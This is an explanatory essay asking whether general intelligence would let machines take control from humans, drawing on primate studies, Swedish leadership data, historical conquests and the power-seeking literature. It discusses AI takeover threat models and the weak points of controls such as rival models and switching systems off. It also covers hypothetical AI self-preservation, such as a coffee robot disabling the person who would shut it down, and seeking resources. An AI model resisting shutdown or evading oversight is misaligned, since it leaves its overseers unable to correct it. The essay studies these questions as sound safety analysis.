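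The experiment by Herrmann and colleagues has weaknesses as a test of why humans dominate. The primatologist Frans de Waal and several colleagues objected in 2008 that the conditions favoured the children, because humans tested both the children and the apes, so only the children dealt with their own species. The children's age matters more here, because two-year-olds do not dominate chimpanzees, and human adults are far better than either at physical reasoning. The adults' advantage comes partly from further brain development and partly from years of learning from others, and the scores do not show how much each contributes. The scores do support the view that human children are unusually good at learning from people before they are unusually good at reasoning about objects.

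### What changed in the last ten thousand years

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. For roughly 97% of that time nobody farmed, and people were one fairly rare large animal among many. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, estimates that perhaps a few hundred thousand people were alive 70,000 years ago. The population was about 4 million by 11,000 years ago, according to *Circling the drain*, and is more than 8 billion today.

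Hunters with stone tools already had some power over other animals. Our World in Data estimates that wild land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago, so a quarter of that weight had gone before farming spread. Such figures are very uncertain. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises the media and campaigners for ignoring this uncertainty in a widely used estimate of wild mammals before the extinctions. Still, the last ten thousand years brought the fall from 90 million tonnes to about 20 million, the growth of the human population, and nearly all the technology that now gives humans control over the fate of gorillas.

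Fossil skulls suggest that the human brain reached its present shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A change in the brain might help explain why people spread out of Africa when they did. It can't easily explain farming, steam engines or the growth since 1850, because researchers know of no change in the brain in that period large enough to account for them. The stock of knowledge did grow, along with the number of people who could add to it and work together.

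The premise that humans hold control because of their general intelligence combines two comparisons, one between species and one between periods. Mental differences are a good explanation for why humans rather than chimpanzees decide what happens to the forest, but a poor one for why humans have so much more power now than they did 100,000 years ago. General intelligence was probably necessary for human dominance, but for most of human history it was not enough.

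Intelligence is still part of the cultural explanation, because general intelligence includes the ability to learn from other people. Boyd and colleagues also think that culture shaped the brain, because a large supply of useful knowledge favoured bigger brains that could store and use it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and proposes that humans' advanced mental abilities resulted largely from selection for passing on culture. If reasoning and culture developed together in this way, it may not make sense to ask which one produced human dominance.

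So the evidence supports a weaker premise, that humans came to dominate because they could learn from one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate, and because it did so for a very long time. A more intelligent machine would threaten human control in the same way only if it could also obtain that knowledge or produce its own.

### Elephants, gnats and a possible threshold

More intelligent species do not generally rule less intelligent ones, as they would tend to if intelligence generally brought control. Carlsmith has noted that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but do not rule them. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, adds in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that elephants do not rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. She counts this as evidence that intelligence is only one advantage among many.

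Intelligence seems to help animals survive, but surviving better does not by itself give them control over other animals. Klotz cites a finding from 2007 research that bird species with relatively large brains die at lower rates in the wild.

Humans have much less control over some animals than over gorillas. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* estimates that insects, spiders and their relatives on land weigh about as much as humans and livestock together, and nearly all of them are wild. Mosquitoes still kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading malaria, although people have been trying to get rid of them for more than a century. Small animals that breed quickly are hard for even the most intelligent species to control. Gorillas are easier to control because their populations are small, they breed slowly and they need land that people can occupy.

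Defenders of the second species argument can reply that control appears only past a threshold of intelligence. Extra intelligence below the threshold helps an animal find food or avoid danger, but a species above it can accumulate technology and become more powerful without any further change in its brain. This fits a pattern that Boyd and colleagues describe. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are much more intelligent than opossums, but none of these species lives in nearly as many habitats as humans do. Humans differ sharply from them in cultural learning, through which even chimpanzees accumulate little or nothing over generations.

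The reply answers the objection about elephants, but it makes the argument about machines less certain. Humans are past the threshold, and a machine more intelligent than people would be too. It might dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees, or it might only be more intelligent, as chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice without dominating them. The first would require a second threshold above human intelligence. We can't learn from animals whether there is one, because none is more intelligent than humans.

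Neanderthals and modern humans come closest to a case of two such species meeting. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made tools and used fire. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. If modern humans displaced them because they were better at reasoning or sharing knowledge, a fairly small advantage was enough. But Neanderthal groups were small and scattered, which may have left them vulnerable anyway, and the two peoples also interbred. Researchers have not settled which of these causes mattered most.

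### Can a machine inherit what people know?

Grace's main objection to the second species argument is that people get much of their power from shared knowledge. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also benefits from banks, the internet and other systems that let millions of strangers work together.

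Grace concludes that intelligence at the level of one human is worth very little by itself: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." We should therefore not expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than a person to outdo a whole society. She mentions the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant people of his time, joined it. On this view, one very intelligent newcomer makes a project go better or faster but does not replace everyone else.

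Grace's example of Alice and Bob shows how much inherited knowledge helps a human, but not that any mind could use it. A chimpanzee in Bob's flat would have the same telephone and bank account but could not use them to order a drink. Boyd and colleagues point out that chimpanzees raised by people do not become human, despite earnest efforts to teach them. Inherited knowledge gives power only to a mind that can take it in, so the example supports the view that intelligence and inherited knowledge are both necessary.

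Unlike Alice, AI systems do not have to start from nothing, because they learn from an enormous quantity of text that people have written. Grace largely grants this. Her best guess is that AI systems will easily beat humans at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. If so, she says, they may be better placed to compete with people than a comparison of individual intelligence would suggest. The 300,000 years humans took to reach their present power would then be a poor guide to how long machines would need.

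Grace's concession has limits, because some knowledge is hard to get from text. People learn by copying habits and by working beside someone skilled, and a factory contains its designers' work in a form that even its owner may not be able to write down. Franklin's library did not teach his men to hunt seals, and the Polar Inuit could not build a kayak from the memory of one. A machine may likewise need practice or a human teacher before it can use a technique it has read about. Grace notes that AI systems could probably learn from these sources too if people gave them the same opportunities as humans. She also points out that a person's power depends on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and people could refuse to do the same for machines.

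Grace's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a single machine, slightly more intelligent than a person, would quickly take over. It is much weaker against the idea that many machines that share what they learn would do so, especially since people can copy an AI system but not von Neumann. Grace says her argument does not rule out great progress by a group of AI systems that together are more capable than a large number of people.

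### Where the comparison breaks down

Dominating other species also doesn't make a species safe. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it, since humans have created threats to their own survival. He judges success by how long a form of life lasts. Horseshoe crabs have survived without general intelligence for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. He concludes that even an AGI with the goals its makers intended could carry the same danger.

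The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weaker than it looks, because it sets one young species against a whole group of related species, many of which have died out in those 450 million years. Klotz agrees that humans are dominant and that general intelligence gives them extraordinary power, so he does not dispute the premise about control. He argues that power over other species doesn't protect a species from its own inventions, and nuclear weapons are enough to show that without the crab comparison.

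A more serious problem for the comparison is that apes did not design humans. The ancestors of today's gorillas could not influence what early humans wanted, test their behaviour, or keep only the safest ones. AI developers can do all of these things, at least in part, because they choose what a system learns from, examine its behaviour, and decide whether to release it. If they do this well, a machine could be much more intelligent than people and still act as they wish.

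Domestic animals are a closer match in one respect, because people bred dogs and cattle for behaviour that suited them. But the breeders were more intelligent than the animals, whereas the designers of a superintelligence would be less intelligent than the system they built. Gorillas show what can happen to a less intelligent species, but they had no say in what humans would be like. No animal has ever designed a mind more capable than its own, so neither case shows whether human designers could keep control.

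## Among people, do the most intelligent rule?

Comparisons between species can't show whether intelligence gives one person power over another when both speak the same language and can draw on the same knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power depends more on other things. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many fields, he writes, then Donald Trump may be the most intelligent person alive, and Stalin was the most intelligent who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, then "the physicists are not running the world" and the most powerful people don't have the most of it.

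Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that lead many people to work with someone. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give a false picture of power because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He therefore doubts that training an AI to write code does much to make it powerful, although he accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives.

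A weakness of the remark about physicists is that few of them try to run the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. If he is right, many able people choose not to seek high office. A fairer test would be limited to people who seek power.

Patel also claims that groups of able people outcompete other groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ predicts their income only modestly, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Able people cooperate and save more, and together they can build things like space shuttles. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, but having many people like him helped Britain win an empire. Trevithick's case doesn't depend on the national IQ scores, which are weak evidence because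 many countries have only small or unrepresentative samples and because wealth raises scores through schooling and nutrition.

Dwarkesh Patel expects something similar from AI. He thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, but no single machine will outthink the world. People could still lose their say over outcomes to such firms, even if no machine seizes power. The distinction between one machine and a group may not last. A reader of Patel's blog replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and pass on its memories.

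### Test scores of politicians and chief executives

Sweden has unusually good data on intelligence and power. For decades, nearly every Swedish man took the same two-day set of military tests at about 18, before he had been to university or held office. A written test measured reasoning and verbal, spatial and technical ability. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability.

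In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched these results, for men born between 1951 and 1980, with records of everyone who stood for a municipal council or parliament from 1982 to 2010. Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the written test, and members of parliament 0.84. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those scores are about 110 and 113. Roughly one man in five scores higher than 113.

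Average scores rose at every step, from candidates who lost, to councillors, to mayors, to members of parliament. Because the losers had also sought office, the pattern suggests that ability helps people who want power to get it, and that differences in who wants power don't fully explain the scores. Family background explains only part of the result, since the average gap between councillors and their own brothers was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population.

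Still, doctors had the highest test scores in the comparison. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had some of the lowest ratings for leadership. These academics scored higher on the tests than the people who hold power, much as Patel's remark about physicists would suggest.

Company bosses show a similar pattern. In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used results from military assessments of 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large firm (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test and higher than 92% on the psychologists' rating, and was taller than 74%. About 17% of these executives had written scores in the top 4%, about four times the share among all men, but most did not.

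Patel suggested that extreme power might correlate less with abstract ability than with height. The Swedish data suggest the opposite, at least for running a company. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted towards becoming a chief executive, giving the psychologists' rating a weight of 58%, the written score 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

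All three traits together left most of the outcome unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better combination than the median large-firm boss. Many had no interest in business, but those who were managers still outnumbered the large-firm bosses by more than a hundred to one. The researchers concluded that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top.

Research on income is less consistent. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average test scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. But in Finland and Norway, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found that scores rose most steeply among the highest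 earners, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The countries are similar enough that neither result can be relied on for the very top. In both studies, scores and earnings rise together over most of the range.

The Finnish and Norwegian data also include some high scorers who earn very little, but almost no top earners with the lowest scores. Another of Patel's readers raised a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. A certain level of intelligence may be nearly required for power, while above that level who gets it depends on other things.

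Grace draws a more sceptical conclusion from such figures. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She accepts that intelligence helps, but sees no reason to think it outweighs money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty.

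### Why a weak correlation can hide a strong effect

Weight matters in boxing, which is why there are weight classes to stop heavyweights from fighting flyweights. Within a single class, though, a boxer's weight is almost no help in predicting who will win. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the members of a group are nearly the same in some trait, that trait can't explain much of the difference between them, however powerful its effects are over a wider range.

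A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that across a very wide range of minds, ability and power correlate at 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Measure both so that their standard deviation, or typical spread, is 1. Then

power = 0.8 × ability + other influences

and the other influences, such as luck and family, must have a spread of 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Now take a group whose ability has only a quarter of the original spread. Ability contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 to the spread of power within the group, while the other influences still contribute 0.6. The correlation becomes

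0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.32

Ability accounts for 64% of the variation in power across the wide range and 10% within the narrow group, even though one more unit of ability brings the same amount of extra power in both.

The Swedish tests covered nearly all men, and so most of the male range of intelligence. But defenders of the second species argument believe that all humans occupy a small part of the range of possible minds. If they are right, even a test of every human would cover only that small part, so the modest lead of mayors and chief executives can't settle what a much more intelligent machine could do.

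Range restriction doesn't show that the machine would win, either. The calculation assumes that the effect of ability is the same outside the group, where nobody has measured it. Each extra unit of intelligence might add less power than the last once a mind can already see most of its options.

Grace replies more directly that humans are not all that similar. In chess, the gap between the best and worst players is about 2,000 Elo points, which means the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Guesses that Grace quotes for the gap between an ordinary amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points. So the gap between the best and worst human players may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone with no skill at all. If people differ that much in general ability too, and the most able still don't rule, range restriction doesn't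 explain why very well.

Her reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that all humans are nearly equal. It is less convincing as evidence about general intelligence, because chess ratings depend on years of practice as well as talent, and most of the lowest-rated players have not practised. Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces, so the game can't show whether a more intelligent party would gain on a rival who starts with more of everything else.

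### How people control experts who know more

People often rely on experts whose work they can't check. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, and few ministers could plan a battle as well as their generals. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it and usually knows more about it. Principals have several ways to keep experts working in their interest, and some of these would transfer to AI better than others.

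| Means of control | How it works on a human expert | Would it work on an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The client can hold back a fee or tie it to results | Poorly, because an AI needs no wage to do the work it was trained for |
| Law | Courts can fine, disqualify or imprison the expert | On its owners and developers, yes; an AI has no property or career to lose |
| Dismissal | The client hires someone else and the expert's reputation suffers | Yes, as long as people can switch it off and manage without it |
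| Rival experts | A second opinion exposes bad advice | Partly, though copies of one model may make the same mistakes or take the same side |
| Shared values | Most surgeons want their patients to live | Only if training succeeds, which is hard to check |
| Mutual need | Experts depend on other people for food, safety and company | For as long as machines need people for power and repairs |

Grace points out that if an AI's earnings go to its owner, the AI has no obvious way to build a fortune. People would lose one means of rewarding it for good behaviour, but they would also cut it off from one of the most common human routes to power. She adds that employers who can't tell what an AI values have reason to prefer a person or a simpler program, even when the AI does the job equally well. Distrust would slow the AI's rise until it became so much better that employers accepted the risk.

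Rival experts are probably the most important item on the list, and the one where the human comparison is most misleading. Doctors compete for patients, testify against each other and disagree about treatments, so a dishonest surgeon doesn't have every other surgeon on their side, and a patient can learn a good deal by asking two. If most expert advice came from copies of a few models, a second opinion might be much less useful. Companies could reduce the problem by using models with different designs and makers.

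Much of the good conduct that people tend to credit to contracts comes from shared values. No contract could specify every decision in a six-hour operation, and the patient is unconscious throughout. The arrangement works because surgeons mostly want what their patients want, and because colleagues have many chances during a surgeon's long training to notice those who don't.

Powerful leaders can still fail if experts control what they hear. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus describes how Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of advisers. Putin depended on informants, spies and senior officers. Because nobody could safely contradict him, people at each level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. People who ran a country or company mainly on the advice of AI systems could end up in the same position.

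Elkus uses the case to make the opposite point, that a machine that had to work through people would also depend on what they told it. He thinks stories of AI takeover leave out the difficulty of dealing with others, who lie, misunderstand, and pursue their own interests. Drivers for Uber and Lyft, for example, banded together to raise fares by tricking the software that managed them. He grants that this doesn't decisively refute the possibility of a takeover. But it suggests that an AI could reason far better than people and still be wrong about what they would do, at least until it had plenty of experience managing them.

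### Are corporations already superhuman?

Grace tests the argument that AI is dangerous by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals. They also have far more ability than any individual. Boeing and Airbus routinely produce airliners, which no single person could design and build. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much, because by the same reasoning corporations should have taken control of the future from humans, and most people don't think they have.

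The usual answer is that corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and their families depend on the same environment as everyone else. Corporations also make decisions slowly, through meetings and emails, and their departments often have different goals. Grace anticipates this answer and suggests that corporations may be too dependent on humans, too unintelligent or too incoherent to take over. But she says the argument about AI should then include the claim that these are the differences that matter.

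A corporation can't act unless thousands of people go to work, and those people can object. A sufficiently capable group of AI systems might do the same planning and office work without employees, and might coordinate better than any company's departments do. The good behaviour of corporations is therefore little reassurance about organisations that no longer need staff. It is still evidence against the idea that being more capable than any individual is enough by itself to rule.

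A company's staff are also a weaker safeguard for outsiders than for its own society. The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600. At Plassey in 1757, its force of about 3,000 defeated roughly 50,000 troops under the ruler of Bengal, after one of his commanders had secretly agreed to hold back. By the early nineteenth century the company governed much of India with an army of some 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers. The British government took over its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion. Being made up of people had kept the company more or less answerable to Parliament in London, but had given the people of Bengal very little protection.

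### When a few hundred took an empire

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are the best-known cases of a small force taking control of a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, may have had 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage, but in the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out and killed hundreds of his men.

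Before Cortés came back, smallpox, which had arrived with the Spaniards, spread through the city that autumn and killed a large part of its population, including Moctezuma's successor. Meanwhile, Cortés gathered tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for generations. When Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, Spaniards were a small minority of the army that took it.

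Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, at Cajamarca in November 1532. Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby, but he came to the meeting with attendants who were mostly unarmed. He had just won a civil war against his brother, which began after their father died, possibly of smallpox that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Huanca and the Cañari, then gave Pizarro food and fighters. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

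There is no reason to think the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so the conquests can't show that intelligence brings control. The Spaniards had steel, horses and ships, which they owed to knowledge accumulated by many societies. Pizarro also had the advantage of knowing how Cortés had seized Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had almost certainly never heard of it.

The conquests do show that greater numbers and possession of the land and food are not enough to keep control. A small group can win if it gets other people to fight for it. The Tlaxcalans had good reason to join Cortés, who offered them a way to be rid of an old enemy. They received privileges afterwards, but as subjects of the Spanish king. An AI system without robots might find helpers in the same way, among people who expected to gain from its success.

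These victories are easy to overrate because people remember the expeditions that worked. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida, with much the same weapons and ambitions as Cortés. Hunger, disease, storms and attacks destroyed the expedition, and four men eventually reached Mexico City. Cortés and Pizarro each benefited greatly from an epidemic and a divided enemy, neither of which they had planned.

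### The baby and the mother

All these cases concern rivals, or people who cooperate for their own advantage. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested a different comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The baby can't outwit, pay or dismiss her, but she responds when it cries because she cares about it. Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct, so that they would still care about people once they became more intelligent than us. He said he did not know how to do this technically.

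The comparison is useful because it challenges the second species argument's hidden assumption that the more intelligent side will use its advantage for itself. But parental care evolved over millions of years, in animals whose genes survived only if their young did. AI developers have no such process to rely on, and a system that had merely learned to sound caring might pass the same tests as one that cared. Even some human mothers neglect their children, despite evolutionary and social pressures against it.

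The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She argued for AI that preserves human dignity and people's ability to act for themselves, which does not fit the position of a baby.

A baby can decide when its mother wakes up, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether it gets its vaccinations, and it couldn't stop her if she chose badly. It influences her a great deal but doesn't control her or most of what happens in its own life. A machine that cared for people in this way might keep them safe and well while making all the important decisions for them. Babies grow up and take over their own affairs, with help from good mothers, but people might never catch up enough to do the same if the machine kept getting more intelligent.

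## Would general intelligence be enough to end human control, or would the machine also need goals?

In Hinton's comparison, the baby is safe because of what its mother wants, which an intelligence test would not measure. Similarly, most definitions of AGI cover what a system can do, but not whether it pursues goals or acts without asking. A machine could in principle match people at every cognitive task and have no goal that gave it a reason to take control from them.

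Aguirre narrows this gap by splitting AGI into three properties, one for each letter. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth and adaptability, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. He uses the term only for systems that match or exceed the most capable humans in all three. In March 2025 he thought that autonomy, which for him includes flexible long-range planning, was behind the other two, and that the big companies were putting vast resources into it.

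Autonomy is different from having goals. A program that books business trips might need a manager's approval for every payment and still plan ingeniously to find the cheapest route, while a thermostat works all winter without approval and plans nothing. People can change a system's autonomy by changing what it may do on its own, but its goals come from how they built or trained it.

Carlsmith includes objectives in his own three properties, which are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some of the tasks that give people power. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough for the system to work out, about as well as a person could, what would follow from gaining or losing power. For example,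 the system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't necessarily a planner in Carlsmith's sense, because it may not have chosen its words to advance any objective. He does count a system that only answers questions as a planner if it plans how to reach its answers.

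Carlsmith's list doesn't include generality, and he says that a system could be dangerous without being an AGI. Generality matters mainly because strategic awareness depends on it. A machine has to know a lot about people, electricity and institutions before it can plan to avoid being switched off, which the chess engine could not do.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith built his 2021 argument on these three properties. He estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, given that the earlier ones did. The last column shows the estimates multiplied together.

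| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build systems with all three properties at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
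| 4. Some systems do seek power in such ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. With low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The May 2022 note raised the total above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. His 65% for the first premise is probably the most outdated, because it came from forecasts made before ChatGPT.

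If we assume that such systems will arrive and that companies will want to build them, the first two premises become 100%, and his 2021 figures for the next three give about a 10% chance of disempowerment by 2070. On those figures, intelligence, planning and strategic awareness together would probably not be enough to end human control. The systems would also need objectives that led them to seek power in ways their makers had not intended, and people would have to fail to correct them.

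He concentrates on power-seeking because other failures are easier to contain. Suppose a flaw in the objectives of an AI that runs an electricity grid makes it supply only one of the two towns it should supply during certain storms. People may suffer, but engineers can take the system offline and fix it. Even radiation from a wrecked nuclear plant, which is very hard to clean up, does nothing to prevent the cleanup, whereas a machine with the goal of keeping its position might try to stop people from correcting it.

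### LeCun's argument from evolution

LeCun thinks people can avoid building machines like that. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*. In a post that The Decoder's *'Apex species'* quotes, he says there is "no doubt" that AI systems will eventually be more intelligent than humans in every field. He still expects humans to remain the "apex species", the one that sets the agenda.

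LeCun argues that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Humans descend from social animals whose rank affected their access to food and mates, so evolution gave many humans a wish for high rank. The strength of that wish varies from person to person and, LeCun says, has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". The cleverest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. In interviews he has also pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling one another, although adult males fight over females.

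LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador applied this to machines in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI never had to survive and reproduce in the wild, so it never developed a survival instinct or the resulting impulse to dominate. *The Selfish Machine* quotes a passage making the same point, "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled". According to Turing Post's *AI taking over the world*, they also argued that the desire to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. If people choose a machine's goals, they can choose harmless ones, and LeCun expects designers to make AI resemble a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

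Pinker had made much the same case in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), where he complains that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and thinks the goal has to come from somewhere else.

One reply is that AI systems may evolve after all, because companies copy and develop the systems that succeed and drop the ones that fail. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, argues that this is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild, since people do the selecting and can favour docile systems. It concedes that the danger would be serious if AI systems escaped supervision and reproduced by themselves. The paper therefore supports LeCun only while people control which systems get copied, and whether they will keep that control is part of the dispute.

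The Swedish data on politicians and chief executives also support him up to a point, because motives and circumstances, not just intelligence, could explain much of who gets those jobs. But his argument deals with machines that want power for its own sake, and a machine might seek it for another reason.

### Why a coffee robot might resist being switched off

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that many different AI systems would have the same few instrumental goals, and Bostrom developed the idea. Carlsmith summarises Bostrom's list as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and gaining resources. An agent doesn't need evolved instincts to have these goals, because if it plans well it will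 notice that it can do more of almost anything if it still exists and has greater abilities and more resources.

In an online debate with LeCun about the Scientific American article, Russell described a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If the robot chooses the plan with the highest expected reward, it presses the button. Russell stressed that it would do so with "no hatred, no desire for power" and "no built-in survival instinct", as reprinted in the French newsletter Parlons Futur.

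*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records LeCun's reply that the robot no longer has a reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He thought one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and incompetent to leave no way of adding them later. He also thought that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to stop the first, would win.

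LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer tried to maximise clicks. Russell replied that Facebook must have stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that capable engineers had nevertheless given it to a system that reached billions of people. This is a good answer to the remark that only stupid people choose bad objectives. The example also partly supports LeCun, because Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective, and the system did nothing to prevent the change.

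Hinton uses the same reasoning as Russell. Asked whether Anthropic's chatbot Claude has a survival instinct, he told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would see the need to survive.

Simple systems have already discovered that resources are useful. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for finding them, but neither team was rewarded for using the blocks and ramps in the game. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp before the game got going. Carlsmith notes that the simulated world was very simple and that it isn't clear how much the players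 planned. The designers also weren't trying to discourage this behaviour, whereas the makers of a commercial system presumably would.

Most people have goals but don't try to take over anything. Carlsmith argues that they would seek more power if it were easier to get. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and the chance of success is small, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Law, conscience and rivals of similar ability also hold people back. A machine with similar goals might have far better opportunities to gain power, so its behaviour while weak would be a poor guide to what it would do later.

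### A choice between one outcome and nine

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, an AI researcher who studied instrumental goals mathematically, writes that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio in their debate with LeCun but found both sides confused. He thought they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given what they believed about the machine's goals and surroundings.

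One could start with a toy example in which a machine chooses between two doors. The left door leads to being switched off, and the right door leads to a choice among nine other outcomes. Nobody knows what the machine wants, so suppose that every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely. Its favourite then has a nine in ten chance of being behind the right door, so a machine that plans well has the same chance of going right. With n outcomes behind the right door, the probability is n/(n + 1). The machine tends to go right because most of the things it might want are there, not because it values the door or its own survival for their own sake.

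Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Roughly, if one option leads to a larger set of later possibilities than another, and the smaller set matches part of the larger one, the best plan for most goals is to take the first option. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with very few later possibilities.

"Most" here means most possible goals, counted as if a machine were equally likely to end up with any of them. But developers don't pick goals at random. If training made stopping on request the favourite outcome of 99 machines out of 100, those 99 would stop, however many outcomes the other choice left open. The theorem is also about perfect planners, and Turner has since warned against treating it as a prediction about trained systems.

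In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted the assumption of random goals but found support for only part of Bostrom's claim. Rational agents with random desires leaned towards choices that give them more options later, leave less to chance, and preserve their present desires. He found no similar lean towards the rest of Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources or becoming more intelligent. The example of the doors helps to explain why. If luck decided which of the nine outcomes happened, the right door would be a lottery, and a machine with random goals would have no general reason to prefer it to the left. Attempts to gain power often resemble lotteries, because they can fail or provoke someone.

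The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems don't establish that an agent would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which the case for catastrophe requires. Many goals may give an agent some reason to keep its options open, but it can do so in harmless ways, such as a household robot charging its battery before starting work.

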